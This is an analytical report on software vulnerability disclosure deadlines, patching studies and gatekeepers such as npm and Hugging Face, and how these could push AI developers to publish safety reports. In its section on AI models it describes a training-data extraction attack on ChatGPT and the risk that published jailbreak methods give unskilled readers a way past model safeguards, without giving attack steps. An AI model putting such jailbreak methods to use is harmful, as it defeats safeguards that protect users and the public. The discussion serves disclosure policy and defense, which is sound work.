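Suppose Project Zero finds a flaw in a chip company's driver, the software that lets a phone use the chip. On day 0 it sends the company a detailed technical description, often with a suggested patch, and says when it will publish.

About a week after reporting a flaw to a vendor, Project Zero publicly announces the report. The announcement names the vendor and product and gives the report date and deadline, but no technical details. Tim Willis of Project Zero introduced this step as a trial in July 2025, mainly to help companies that build on the vendor's code. For example, a phone maker can learn from the announcement to expect a fix from its chip supplier. Its customers stay exposed until it passes that fix on to them.

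The chip company then has to confirm the flaw and write, test and release a fix. Google Project Zero's earlier rules, in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, usually gave users 30 days to install a fix before the details came out. On November 13, 2026, Silvanovich announced a single fixed date instead (*Policy and Disclosure*, 2026).

| When the vendor releases a fix | Details published under the earlier rules | Details published under the new rules |
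|---|---|---|
| Day 47 | Day 77 | Day 90 |
| Day 83 | Day 113 | Day 90 |
| Day 100, with a grace period | Day 120 | Day 90 |
| No fix in sight | Day 90 | Day 90 |

A vendor that takes 83 days to release a fix now leaves its users one week to install it. Silvanovich argues that the previous 30-day period no longer protected users, because attackers can use language models to work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately.

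Project Zero allows few changes to the publication date. It publishes earlier if the vendor asks, and may do so if someone else has already revealed the details. When Project Zero last updated its list, Google had extended the deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases. One extended deadline was 216 days, for Spectre and Meltdown, a group of flaws in computer processors. Under the earlier rules, a vendor could not gain time by insisting that a flaw was harmless. If it refused to issue a patch, Project Zero published the details with its own assessment of the refusal. A separate Google policy has set a seven-day deadline for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

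### Why vendors take the deadline seriously

A researcher who has found a serious flaw already has the information and can publish it alone, while a customer who wants a safety report needs others to join the demand. In Hirschman's terms, the researcher's "voice" (complaint) has force even without "exit" (customers leaving).

A small calculation shows what the deadline changes. Let k be the extra cost of fixing a flaw quickly, H the harm to the vendor if attackers learn of it before there is a fix, and r the chance that they find it by themselves. A vendor that cares only about money hurries after a private report if

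r × H > k

If a researcher is certain to publish a flaw, attackers are certain to learn of it, so the vendor hurries to fix it if an attack would cost more than hurrying. Suppose hurrying costs $200,000 and an attack would cost the vendor $1 million. Without a deadline, a 10% chance that attackers find the flaw makes the expected harm from waiting $100,000, so the vendor waits. If the researcher will publish at a deadline, the expected harm from missing it is $1 million, so the vendor hurries.

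A disclosure deadline works only if the vendor believes the researcher will publish. Researchers have a professional reason to do so, because publishing a flaw earns them credit. CERT/CC observes that reports often increase a few months before big security conferences, where researchers present new attacks, and advises vendors to prepare for "seemingly inflexible deadlines". Project Zero's record of publishing also makes its deadlines credible.

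Unlike most downstream developers, Project Zero's researchers work full time on finding flaws, and their employer, Google, competes with many of the vendors they report to. Of 376 flaws they reported between 2019 and 2021, 96 were in Microsoft's products, 85 in Apple's and 60 in Google's own, for which the team says it follows the same rules. An independent researcher can also set a deadline, but only after finding a flaw, so a programmer who merely wants to know how a product fails has nothing to publish.

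### Whether deadlines make vendors faster

Project Zero's Ryan Schoen reviewed those 376 reports. Vendors had fixed 351 of the flaws (93.4%) and refused to fix 14. The other 11 were still open, eight of them past the deadline. In Schoen's breakdown of 346 fixes, 294 arrived within 90 days, 34 in the grace period and 18 later. Fixes took an average of 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 and 52 days for those reported in 2021.

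These figures don't show how much the deadline contributed, because there was no comparison group of similar flaws reported without one. Vendors may have become faster for other reasons, and Project Zero's researchers changed what they looked at from year to year. Schoen also cautions that vendors may handle the team's reports faster than other people's, partly because they know the team will publish. That would be an effect of the deadline, but some of the gain may come from delaying fixes for other flaws. Project Zero understands that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without a deadline.

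Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, compared flaws that were public with flaws that were still private. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website, and used a *hazard model*, which estimates the chance that a vendor releases a patch at a given moment if it has not yet done so. A common form of the model is

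h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βD + controls)

Here h(t) is that chance at time t, and h₀(t) is its baseline. D is 1 if the flaw is public and 0 if it is private, so disclosure multiplies the chance by e^β, which Arora and colleagues estimated at nearly 2.5. For example, if disclosure raises a vendor's chance of releasing a patch on any day from 1% to 2.5%, the average wait falls from 100 days to 40. They also found that vendors patched severe flaws sooner and that open source vendors were faster than others.

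Derek Jones reanalyzed data from these researchers in a 2016 post on his blog, Shape of Code, titled *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* A simple plot suggested that disclosure slows patching, because public flaws went unpatched for longer than private ones. Jones suggested that researchers tend to keep the most dangerous flaws private, and that vendors fix those first. Using a hazard model that controlled for severity, year and type of vendor, he concluded that private flaws took about 35% longer to patch. A later version put the figure at 63%. By his analysis, disclosure does help, but less than the published estimate suggests.

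Jones seems to have interpreted his model backwards. Its outcome is the release of a patch, so a positive coefficient normally means that the patch comes sooner. The coefficient for private flaws averages about 0.3, and e^0.3 is 1.35, so private flaws have a 35% *higher* chance of getting a patch at any moment. The model's other results support this interpretation, since severe flaws and open source vendors also have positive coefficients, and Arora and colleagues found that both meant faster patches.

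The direction of the effect also changes from year to year. Jones's coefficients imply that, for a flaw of average severity, the chance of a patch was about 2.8 times as high for private flaws as for public ones in 2001, 1.4 times in 2002 and 0.7 times in 2003. Only the 2003 figure fits the idea that disclosure speeds up patching. Jones called the model's fit very poor, so his result doesn't refute the published estimate, but it shows how much the answer depends on the adjustments. Researchers choose which flaws to publish, and if they publish a flaw because the vendor is slow, disclosure will appear to cause delay.

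McQueen and colleagues avoided some of this difficulty by studying a policy change. On August 4, 2010, the Zero Day Initiative, which had previously set no deadline, announced that it would give vendors six months. The researchers compared 56 flaws reported at least six months before the announcement with 81 reported in the 87 days after it.

| | Before the deadline | After the deadline |
|---|---|---|
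| Flaws reported | 56 | 81 |
| No patch within six months | 51.8% | 25.9% |
| Median time to publication | 190 days | 118 days |
| Published without a patch | 1 | 12 |

The share of flaws that took more than six months halved, a drop unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.001). But more users learned of flaws they could not yet fix. The Zero Day Initiative evidently enforced its rule, because 16 older unpatched flaws became public within days of their shared deadline in February 2011.

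This is better evidence than Project Zero's success rate, but it is a before-and-after comparison of fairly few flaws, and the second group may have been easier to fix. It also concerns a six-month deadline, and McQueen and colleagues found no data that firmly supported or refuted deadlines of 45 or 60 days. In a larger set of 473 flaws, about 15% became public within 45 days and 64% within 182 days.

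### The shorter deadlines of November 2026

Two of the organizations that report the most serious flaws have now decided that 90 days is too long.

| Who reports the flaw | Start date | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | November 13, 2026 | 90 days, with no grace period |
| Project Zero | February 2, 2027 | 60 days |
| Project Zero | January 3, 2028 | 30 days |
| Anthropic, for high and critical severity | January 1, 2027 | 30 days |
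| Anthropic, for other flaws | January 1, 2027 | 45 days |

Both give the same main reason, which is that AI models have become good at finding vulnerabilities, so an attacker is more likely to find the same flaw while the vendor is working on it. This raises r in the earlier calculation even without a deadline, and secrecy protects users for less time. Silvanovich adds that Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year. It no longer has time to negotiate grace periods or argue about whether a fix is good enough, and a fixed date avoids both.

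The vendors that Project Zero consulted had three objections to an immediate cut:

- Attackers would learn of unfixed flaws while vendors were still improving their processes.
- Vendors would fix Project Zero's flaws ahead of more serious ones from other sources.
- Vendors that could not meet the deadline might stop trying.

Project Zero phased in the change in response. The first objection seems the strongest. If vendors had worked at their past speed with no grace period, Project Zero would have published about 15% of its flaws since 2015 before a fix was ready. With a 30-day limit, that share would be far higher. Between 2019 and 2021, fixes took an average of 25 days for Linux, 69 for Apple and 83 for Microsoft. Writing a fix often takes less time than releasing it. For WebKit, the engine inside Apple's Safari browser, programmers took about 12 days to make a patch public, and Apple took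 another 61 to ship it. AI that writes patches won't shorten those 61 days much unless vendors also change how they release updates.

Project Zero used to argue that publishing an unfixed flaw did little harm, because turning its reports into a working attack took skill that few attackers had. Its new policy is based partly on the fact that AI has made this easier. That is a reason to fix flaws faster, but it also makes publishing them more dangerous when a vendor misses the deadline.

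Anthropic admitted in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that it had still not published some high- and critical-severity flaws more than 90 days after reporting them, although its policy called for publication. It gave the maintainers of the affected projects another 30 days. Waiting may have been better for users than publishing, but vendors learn from such cases whether a deadline will be enforced. The new policy also allows more time for critical infrastructure and for flaws that require changes to a technical standard.

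The number of reports makes enforcement harder. On May 22, 2026, Anthropic's public dashboard showed 1,596 reported flaws in 281 open source projects, and 97 of the flaws had known fixes (Coopersmith, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, 2026). By November 2, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of 629 fixes (Anthropic, 2026). Even if all 629 fixes were for the first 1,596 flaws, more than 60% of those early flaws had no known fix after five months. Anthropic believes its count of fixes is too low, but the security company VulnCheck found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's records (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026).

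A deadline can change a vendor's priorities, but many of these projects depend on volunteers, who cannot hire more programmers when reports pile up. Some asked Anthropic to slow down, according to an article on longform.social. Fixes can take months even after a flaw is published. *Tracing Vulnerabilities in Maven* (2025), a study of a large library of Java software, found that when flaws became public before there was a patch, maintainers took 78 days to fix the critical ones and 151 days to fix those of low severity.

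OpenAI has proposed a different process for critical flaws in very widely used software. Maintainers would decide who learns of a flaw first, starting with organizations that can protect others (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*). OpenAI did not set the length of the disclosure window and asked maintainers and researchers for advice on it.

### Applying deadlines to AI models

Researchers have already applied a 90-day disclosure deadline to a chatbot. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found a way to make ChatGPT output text it had memorized from its training data. They told OpenAI on August 30 and published their findings on November 28, in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They did not need OpenAI's permission, and developers building on the model learned about a problem that affected their own products.

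Outsiders can find many such flaws by testing a model, but they cannot see the results of the developer's own tests. If the developer leaves a bad result out of its system card, a researcher can only complain, when the 90-day deadline passes, that a result seems to be missing. Deadlines therefore let outsiders press developers about flaws the outsiders discover, but give them very little influence over what the safety report includes.

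It is also harder to say when a model's flaw is fixed. A software patch can often remove a flaw completely. But if an update reduces how often a model answers a certain kind of harmful request from 20 times in 100 to 2, the developer may call the flaw fixed, while a hospital using the model may disagree. The update may also make the model refuse harmless questions. Project Zero's new rule works better here than the old one, because it sets the date without requiring anyone to decide whether a fix is good enough. However, a deadline can't protect people who keep using an old copy of an open-weight model.

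Publishing every detail of a flaw can be more dangerous with an AI model than with ordinary software. Project Zero's reports usually describe one part of an attack, and a criminal has to build the rest. But a reader with no technical skill might be able to use a method for getting past a model's safeguards as soon as it is published. For dangerous flaws, researchers could follow the example of Project Zero's early announcements and publish only that the flaw exists, which models have it and how often they fail. Downstream developers could use that information to choose a model or add their own safeguards. However, the model's developer would have less incentive to fix the flaw quickly, because attackers would learn less.

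Software researchers also track flaws in a shared public catalog, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each flaw a number so that researchers, vendors and customers can be sure they are discussing the same one. Of the 97 fixed flaws on Anthropic's dashboard in May 2026, 88 had a CVE record or an advisory on GitHub. A catalog like this suits programming errors better than a model's tendency to give bad medical advice, which may vary with the wording of the question and appear in several companies' models.

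Longpre and colleagues (2025) proposed an equivalent for AI in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. It has three parts:

- Researchers would use a standard report that identifies the model and describes the flaw, and would follow agreed rules of conduct.
- Developers would run disclosure programs that accept many kinds of flaw and legally protect people who report them in good faith.
- A shared system would pass each report to every company whose products it might affect.

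A central body that could tell all affected developers about a flaw at once would be especially useful to downstream developers, because a researcher who finds a flaw in one model usually has no way of knowing which applications use it or which other models share the weakness. But developers would still have to agree on what counts as a flaw, and a laboratory may accept an answer that a researcher considers dangerous. Project Zero deals with such disagreements by publishing its own assessment, which works because other programmers can usually check it. They may find it harder to check a claim about a model that has since changed.

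People who test models have weaker legal protection than the software precedent might suggest. Someone looking for flaws in a downloaded program can work on their own computer without the vendor noticing, but testing a closed model requires an account, which the company can restrict, as the Stanford HAI review noted. The company can therefore stop the research before there is anything to report, without suing anyone. A *safe harbor*, a promise not to punish people who follow certain rules, would remove much of this risk if it covered account bans as well as lawsuits.

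*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* found no safe harbor in any of the ten measures it examined. The survey is about researchers who use AI models to test other systems, and it found that the measures create no new offenses for them. Its concern is that developers with a legal duty to prevent cyberattacks will refuse more requests from legitimate researchers. Connecticut's law reduces the problem by defining a cyberattack as unauthorized access, which excludes tests that the owner has approved. However, a model developer can still treat such a test as misuse.

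AI companies have adopted parts of what Longpre and colleagues proposed. Several invite reports from outsiders and pay for some of them. But the deadlines Anthropic announced in November apply to flaws it finds in other people's software. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* generally excludes reports that outsiders make to Anthropic, which fall under a separate policy. OpenAI's 2025 bounty for defeating GPT-5's biological safeguards offered up to $25,000 and required participants to sign a nondisclosure agreement covering their findings. That condition is defensible when the subject is biological weapons, but a researcher who accepts it can no longer set a disclosure deadline, because OpenAI decides what the public learns.

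## Registries, model hubs, journals and corporate buyers that set conditions

Software registries, model hubs, scientific journals and large customers are *gatekeepers*, meaning they control access to an audience or a sale. They can ask for a developer's own test results and turn the developer away if it refuses, whereas a security researcher can publish only what they have found.

Gatekeepers have more power than scattered customers, who have to notice a missing report and then leave one by one. A gatekeeper that checks every submission notices every omission, so in the earlier inequality q is 1 and s is the whole share of revenue that depends on its approval. The invented company with $50 million in revenue would publish its ordinary safety report for any gatekeeper that controlled more than 2.6% of that revenue. For the report that does $5 million of harm, the threshold is 10.6%.

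Some gatekeepers offer developers a voluntary badge. Some make the safer option the default, which people can turn off, and others refuse anyone who doesn't meet their conditions. Open source gatekeepers have tried all three.

### Badges on software packages

JavaScript programmers download most of their shared code from a registry called npm. Many projects there display badges, small images that show information such as whether the latest version passed its tests. *Adding Sparkle to Social Coding* (Trockman, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) examined 294,941 npm packages and found at least one badge on 46% of them. The most common badge, on 31.5%, showed whether the software had built successfully on a testing service. A badge from Snyk, which tracks known vulnerabilities, appeared on only 0.3%.

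Anyone can post a badge that says contributions are welcome, but a badge that displays the result of an automated test is harder to fake because the project has to pass the test. Trockman and colleagues found that test-based badges were more reliable guides to a project's quality. For instance, packages with a badge from a service that checks for outdated components had 27% higher odds of being fully up to date, after controls for popularity, number of components and time since the last update.

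This is a small gain for someone choosing a package. The researchers' model explained 17.3% of the variation without badges and 17.4% with them, so a user could learn nearly as much from the other information on the page. The badge also may not have caused the better upkeep. In a sample of 1,761 packages, components became about 2.5 times fresher around the time a project adopted its first badge, then slowly went out of date. Trockman and colleagues suspect that maintainers often tidy up the project when they add badges.

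Maintainers, who display badges, also value them more than the outside contributors who see them. In a survey, 88% of 32 maintainers considered badges a sign of quality, compared with 53% of 57 outside contributors.

A safety badge for AI models would probably spread quickly if it were easy to get. None of the model developers Ajibode and colleagues surveyed expected hub-issued badges to be hard to adopt. But downstream developers would learn something from a badge only if it showed the result of a test that a model could fail.

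### Scoring projects automatically

A gatekeeper can also rate projects without waiting for maintainers to volunteer. Scorecard, a tool the Open Source Security Foundation launched in November 2020, scans a project's public code and gives it up to 10 points for each of 18 security practices. The total score gives more weight to practices that are riskier to neglect.

In *OpenSSF Scorecard*, Zahan, Kanakiya and colleagues (2022) collected scores for 832,422 npm packages and 191,483 packages from PyPI, the main registry for Python. Only 3.2% of the npm packages and 2.6% of the PyPI packages had a security policy, a short file that explains how to report a flaw. Only 1,665 npm packages, or 0.2%, had a best-practices badge, which requires maintainers to document how they work. The 46% in the earlier study therefore reflects how easy most badges are to obtain.

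Scorecard also gave empty projects full marks on four checks because they had no code and therefore no dangerous code. The Scorecard team agreed to fix this. A safety score for AI models could have the same flaw if it rewarded developers for reporting no failures even when they hadn't looked for any.

Researchers disagree about whether high scores mean safer software. In *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022) found that packages with higher scores had more reported vulnerabilities. However, their models explained only 9% to 12% of the variation. Well-run projects may also attract more people who look for and report flaws.

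A larger study, *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025), found the opposite and attributed the earlier result to a small sample of 2,422 packages and incomplete counts of vulnerabilities. It examined 146,951 npm projects and matched those scoring above the median with lower-scoring projects of similar age, size, downloads, and number of contributors and components. The higher-scoring projects had about 1.9 fewer open vulnerabilities but took about 75 days longer to replace vulnerable components. The average replacement time for all projects with such data was roughly three years. The delay seemed to come mostly from small, old projects, for which security procedures may be a burden.

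The reduction of 1.9 may also be partly an artifact. One of Scorecard's 18 checks is whether a project has unfixed vulnerabilities. If the researchers left that check in the total, projects with fewer vulnerabilities would score higher by definition.

### npm's login requirement

Npm has had much more success with a hard condition, the use of two-factor authentication. This requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. It is free, takes minutes to set up, and makes it much harder for an attacker to take over a popular package with a stolen password, but few programmers used it by choice. GitHub's *Software security starts with the developer* put the share at 6.44% of npm users in May 2022, and at 16.5% of active users of GitHub, which owns npm.

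By then npm had begun to require it, starting with the packages that could do the most damage.

| Date | Who had to comply |
|---|---|
| February 2022 | Maintainers of the 100 packages that the most other packages depend on |
| November 2022 | Maintainers of packages with over 1 million weekly downloads or over 500 dependents |
| From March 2023 | Selected groups of people who contribute code on GitHub |

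GitHub introduced mandatory two-factor authentication (2FA) in stages. *Top-100 npm package maintainers now require 2FA* (2022) announced the first stage, and *High-impact package maintainers now require 2FA* (2022) announced the second, with 15 days' notice for affected maintainers. GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024) covers the third stage and reports that nearly 95% of the contributors who received the requirement in 2023 enrolled.

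The rise from 6.44% or 16.5% to 95% somewhat overstates the change, because GitHub chose whom to include and the percentages cover different groups. But people outside the requirement apparently did not adopt two-factor authentication in large numbers. Among all active contributors, including those the rule did not cover, its use rose by 54%. If the starting rate was near 16.5%, that increase would have brought it to only about 25%.

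Several features made the rule easy to enforce. GitHub could check automatically whether an account had a second factor, so it did not need to judge anyone's answers. It improved the setup process before gradually introducing the requirement, and requests for help with two-factor login fell by a third. PyPI, RubyGems and Amazon's cloud service adopted requirements of their own, so reluctant programmers had fewer alternatives.

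The rule also had a loophole for the many projects that publish new versions automatically. A program cannot type a code from a phone, so npm let these projects use access tokens that bypass the second factor. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) introduced a token that can only submit a version for a person to approve. Npm aims to stop direct publishing with the older tokens in January 2027, more than four years after the rule for popular packages took effect.

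npm also changed a default that had let packages run their own scripts on a programmer's computer as soon as they were installed, which gave malicious packages an easy way in. Poireault (2026), in *GitHub to Update npm to Thwart Software Supply Chain Attacks*, reported in June that npm would disable these scripts. According to Trent (2026), in *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026*, version 12 has done so since July 8 unless the programmer approves a package, so programmers who do nothing get the safer behavior.

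It is unclear whether community expectations brought about any of this. GitHub said it introduced the login rule because of a series of takeovers in which attackers used npm accounts without a second factor. When a registry spreads malicious code, its own users soon complain. A model hub faces less pressure when somebody uses a downloaded model for fraud, because the victims usually don't know where the model came from.

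### Software bills of materials

A *software bill of materials* (SBOM) lists the components inside a program, so that customers can check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. By 2011, programmers had a common format for these lists, which they used mainly to track licenses. The format grew out of programmers' own practice, but much of the later demand for SBOMs came from the US government.

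In May 2021 President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on cybersecurity. As Zahan and colleagues recount, the White House then required companies selling software to federal agencies to attest that they had developed it securely. Agencies could also ask for a software bill of materials (SBOM), but the rule did not require one. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the government-wide rule and left each agency to set its own terms. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to draw up an SBOM from December 2027, though they need not publish it.

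The effects of custom and purchasing are hard to separate, partly because many suppliers give SBOMs only to their customers. Still, a decade of custom had not made SBOMs routine before the government took an interest, and its later retreat shows that a purchasing condition lasts only as long as the buyer wants it.

AI has an equivalent, which lists the data and earlier models used to build a model. No large buyer requires such lists yet, and Ajibode and colleagues observe that they are not widely used. In their survey, 60% of model developers expected resistance to a mandatory standard for these lists, compared with 34.7% of downstream developers. One model developer compared the task to "trying to count every grain of sand on a beach". Some downstream developers were also skeptical, because automated tools cannot recover facts that nobody recorded and may fill the gaps with errors.

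### What Hugging Face requires, suggests and fills in

Hugging Face is the nearest thing AI has to npm, and its documentation rules are much weaker than npm's login rule.

| Item | How Hugging Face handled it in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Model card | Optional. A model without one has a blank page |
| Evaluation results | Suggested by the card template |
| Risks and limitations | Suggested by the card template |
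| Carbon emissions | Suggested, and sometimes filled in by training tools |
| Number of parameters | Displayed automatically if the file format allows it |
| Sexual or otherwise unsuitable content | Labeled by the developer or a moderator |

The last row shows that Hugging Face does supervise what people upload. It has chosen not to do so for safety information.

The template has put risk headings on many model cards, but little information under them. Chakraborti and colleagues found a risk heading in the cards of 21.6% of ready-to-use models, but only 2.2% had anything under it that the developer had written. In roughly nine out of ten cards with the heading, the section was empty or automatically generated. Some training tools create a card from the template and insert the phrase "More information needed", which nobody then replaces. Hugging Face's guidance assigns the risk section to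 a "sociotechnical expert", but more than 86% of these models came from accounts with a single member, who was unlikely to have such an expert available.

Tools do better when they have real information to insert. Liang and colleagues found 639 cards with a section on environmental impact and concluded that tools had apparently generated that section in 542 of them (84.8%). The text of those sections exactly matched the standard wording of two Hugging Face products, AutoNLP and AutoTrain, which train a model for the user and write part of its card, including an estimate of carbon emissions.

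Emissions sections became more common between 2020 and 2022, while limitations sections became rarer. Ease of reporting is a more likely reason than developers suddenly caring more about carbon than about their models' flaws. The training software already recorded how much computing it had used, so reporting the figure took no effort. But this was automatic only for people who used those tools, so emissions sections stayed rare.

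### From pickle files to safetensors

A change of file format shows what a hub can achieve when it controls a default that nearly everyone uses. Developers used to save most models as *pickle* files, a general format for storing Python objects. A pickle file can contain instructions as well as data, so an attacker can hide a program that runs when someone loads the model.

In 2022 Hugging Face introduced *safetensors*, a format that holds only a model's numbers and a short description of them. It paid for an outside security audit together with two other AI organizations, and offered a program to convert existing models. In late 2023 its widely used Transformers library began saving models as safetensors by default. Hugging Face still allows pickle files, but it scans them and warns users about suspicious ones.

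By June 2024, a substantial minority of models used safer formats. Hugging Face displays a model's number of parameters if the developer has stored the model correctly as safetensors or GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers. Chakraborti and colleagues found this number for 140,783 of 456,545 ready-to-use models, or 31%. This share understates the effect of the new default because the total includes models from before the change, but the 31% also includes GGUF files, which spread for other reasons.

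Developers had little reason to object. Safetensors files load faster, developers who updated the library got the new format without doing anything else, and the change disclosed nothing embarrassing. Both c and d in the inequality were close to zero, whereas a safety evaluation takes work and may produce a bad result.

### Why hubs do not require safety evaluations

A hub's software can check a model's file format or count its parameters, but it can't determine whether the developer tested the model for dangerous behavior or reported the results honestly. People would have to read the reports and decide which tests apply to a chatbot, a speech recognizer or a leaf classifier. If a rule required only that the section be filled in, developers would probably write more text that is as uninformative as "More information needed" but harder to recognize as filler.

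The hub would also lose models. If Hugging Face had required a genuine risk section in June 2024 and nobody had responded, it would have had to remove about 446,000 of its 456,545 ready-to-use models. Many hobbyists would have given up rather than write the section. Larger developers could have moved to a rival such as Alibaba's ModelScope. People visit Hugging Face for its models, so every departure would make the site less useful, which would matter to a company that earns money from paid hosting and services. A hub that approves safety reports might also worry about being blamed if an approved model causes harm.

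Npm's experience suggests that starting with the most popular models would take less work. A rule covering only the 500 most-downloaded models would leave hobbyists alone, and a small team could read the reports. About a quarter of those models lacked safety-specific fields in Chae and colleagues' count. But Hugging Face has the least power over the developers of the most popular models. Removing Alibaba's Qwen models, for example, would hurt Hugging Face's users as much as Alibaba.

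Hugging Face could instead test popular models itself and display the results by default, as it does the number of parameters. This is practical for simple tests, since its Open LLM Leaderboard collected complete results for 7,173 models. Testing with a standard set of harmful requests would take computing time and miss many dangers, and makers could train their models to pass. Still, downstream developers would see a result for every popular model, including those whose makers would rather not publish one.

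For downstream developers who want such a rule, hubs are a better target than individual model developers, because persuading one hub could change the behavior of hundreds of companies. LMArena's quick response to the Llama 4 dispute shows that a gatekeeper that depends on its users' trust may listen.

### Peer review of DeepSeek-R1

A scientific journal can enforce its rules without software by refusing to publish a paper until the authors answer the reviewers. The Chinese company DeepSeek went through this review process with R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers.

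DeepSeek released R1's weights in January 2025 with a preprint, a paper that has not been peer reviewed. The preprint mentioned that R1 had been trained to give less harmful answers, and that this training made it refuse some questions on a Chinese test of factual knowledge. But the preprint included no safety test results.

*Nature* published a revised version that September, after eight experts had reviewed it. The journal also released the reviewers' comments and DeepSeek's replies. In an accompanying editorial, *Bring us your LLMs*, it recounted that reviewers had pointed out the lack of information about safety tests, including how easily someone could turn R1 into an unsafe model. DeepSeek responded with a safety report in the supplementary material. The additions included:

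- results on public safety benchmarks and on DeepSeek's own tests, with comparisons to rival models;
- tests in many languages and against jailbreaks;
- a warning that jailbroken versions could give workable plans for making explosives, and that further training could weaken the model's safeguards.

DeepSeek concluded that R1 alone was moderately safe, about as safe as a May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and much safer with an additional system that screens conversations for risk. This distinction is useful to downstream developers because a company that downloads the weights gets only the model and has to add the screening itself.

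This is one of the clearest cases of an expectation without legal force producing safety disclosure. DeepSeek described the same model twice and included safety results only after reviewers asked for them. It might have published them eventually anyway, but nothing in the preprint suggested that it would.

The reviewers, however, were researchers rather than customers, and they had leverage because DeepSeek wanted to publish in *Nature*. A company that doesn't want a scientific publication can ignore a journal. Peer review also took far longer than a typical product launch, so developers had been using R1 for about eight months before they could read the safety report. By then DeepSeek had released newer models.

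### Large customers

A large customer can ask for a safety report before signing a contract, when the developer most wants to please it. In the example of the company with $50 million in revenue, any customer worth more than $1.3 million a year could get the ordinary safety report without help from other customers.

The US government has begun to ask for such documents when it buys large language models. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-26-04, which tells federal agencies to obtain an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; guidance for users; and a way for users to report bad answers. The memorandum's purpose is to keep ideological bias out of the government's AI systems, so a supplier could probably satisfy it without reporting whether its model helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

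Private companies can set similar terms. Banks and hospitals routinely send software suppliers security questionnaires, and they can add questions about jailbreaks, invented facts or leaks of customer data. This may be one reason companies that sell mainly to businesses score higher in Stanford's transparency index, although they may also find it easier to document their products.

Information that customers obtain this way often stays private. A developer loses much less by sending a bad test result to one bank under a confidentiality agreement than by posting it where journalists and rivals can read it, so it will agree to share many things privately that it would refuse to publish. The bank has no particular reason to pass the result on, especially to competing banks. A small firm building on the same model learns nothing from the exchange unless a large customer insists on a contract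 that requires the developer to publish the report.

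## Public criticism of labs that omit safety reports

Most companies that build on a model are too small to make a published safety report a condition of sale. They can still complain in public, as can journalists, lawmakers and employees of rival labs. Missing reports are easy to criticize because anyone can see that a model is on sale without a published report. The table lists the best-known cases since early 2025. SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which SpaceX acquired in February 2026.

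| Model | Came out | What critics found missing | What the developer published |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | February 2025 | System card | System card, weeks later |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March 2025 | Model card | Six-page card after three weeks, longer report in late June |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | System card | No report planned |
| xAI Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | Model card | Card in August |
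| OpenAI GPT-5.4 Pro | March 5, 2026 | Safety results for the Pro version | Card for GPT-5.4 Thinking only |
| SpaceXAI Grok 4.5 | July 8, 2026 | Model card | Card dated July 14 |
| SpaceXAI Grok 4.6 | August 12, 2026 | Model card | Card dated August 12 |

### Three releases in early 2025

OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, weeks before publishing its system card. Google's delay in publishing a safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro drew more coverage, partly because Google had advertised the model as its most capable and partly because it had promised governments such reports. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) lists three promises. At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish a safety report for every major release more powerful than the state of the art. It made similar commitments under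 a G7 code of conduct that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

On April 2, a Google spokesperson told Fortune that model cards were "forthcoming". The magazine published its article a week later, and the card came out about a week after that. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quoted Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, who called the six-page card "meager". The card lacked results from red-teaming, in which testers try to trick a model into giving dangerous answers. Bankston suspected that Google either had not finished its tests or had decided to hold back the results until the model's full release.

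Google's explanation was closer to the second. It called Gemini 2.5 Pro a preview, promised a fuller report with the final version, and said it would publish such reports once per model family. Meanwhile, it was offering the model widely to American college students. By calling it a preview, Google could put it into general use about three months before publishing the full report.

The press coverage may have sped up the card's release, but even before the first article appeared, Google had said the card was coming. The longer report in late June also roughly followed Google's plan. The coverage seems to have affected when Google published more than whether it did.

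Sixty British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind on August 29 of breaking its Seoul commitments, in a letter that the activist group PauseAI published. The longer report had been out for two months, so the letter cannot have prompted it. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), the lawmakers asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for safety reports, and to name its outside testers and the dates of their tests. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. It also confirmed that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5, which it had declined to say in April, but it gave no test results.

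Despite criticism, OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1. It said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. But OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. Its tests of GPT-4o had found some risks, all below the level at which it would have withheld the model. Without a report, outsiders could not tell whether GPT-4.1 was still below that level.

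OpenAI's reason makes some sense if the aim is to find the first model that could help someone build a weapon, but much less to a company that runs a customer-service agent on GPT-4.1. That company needs to know how GPT-4.1 fails, and a system card for a more expensive model does not help.

### Grok 4

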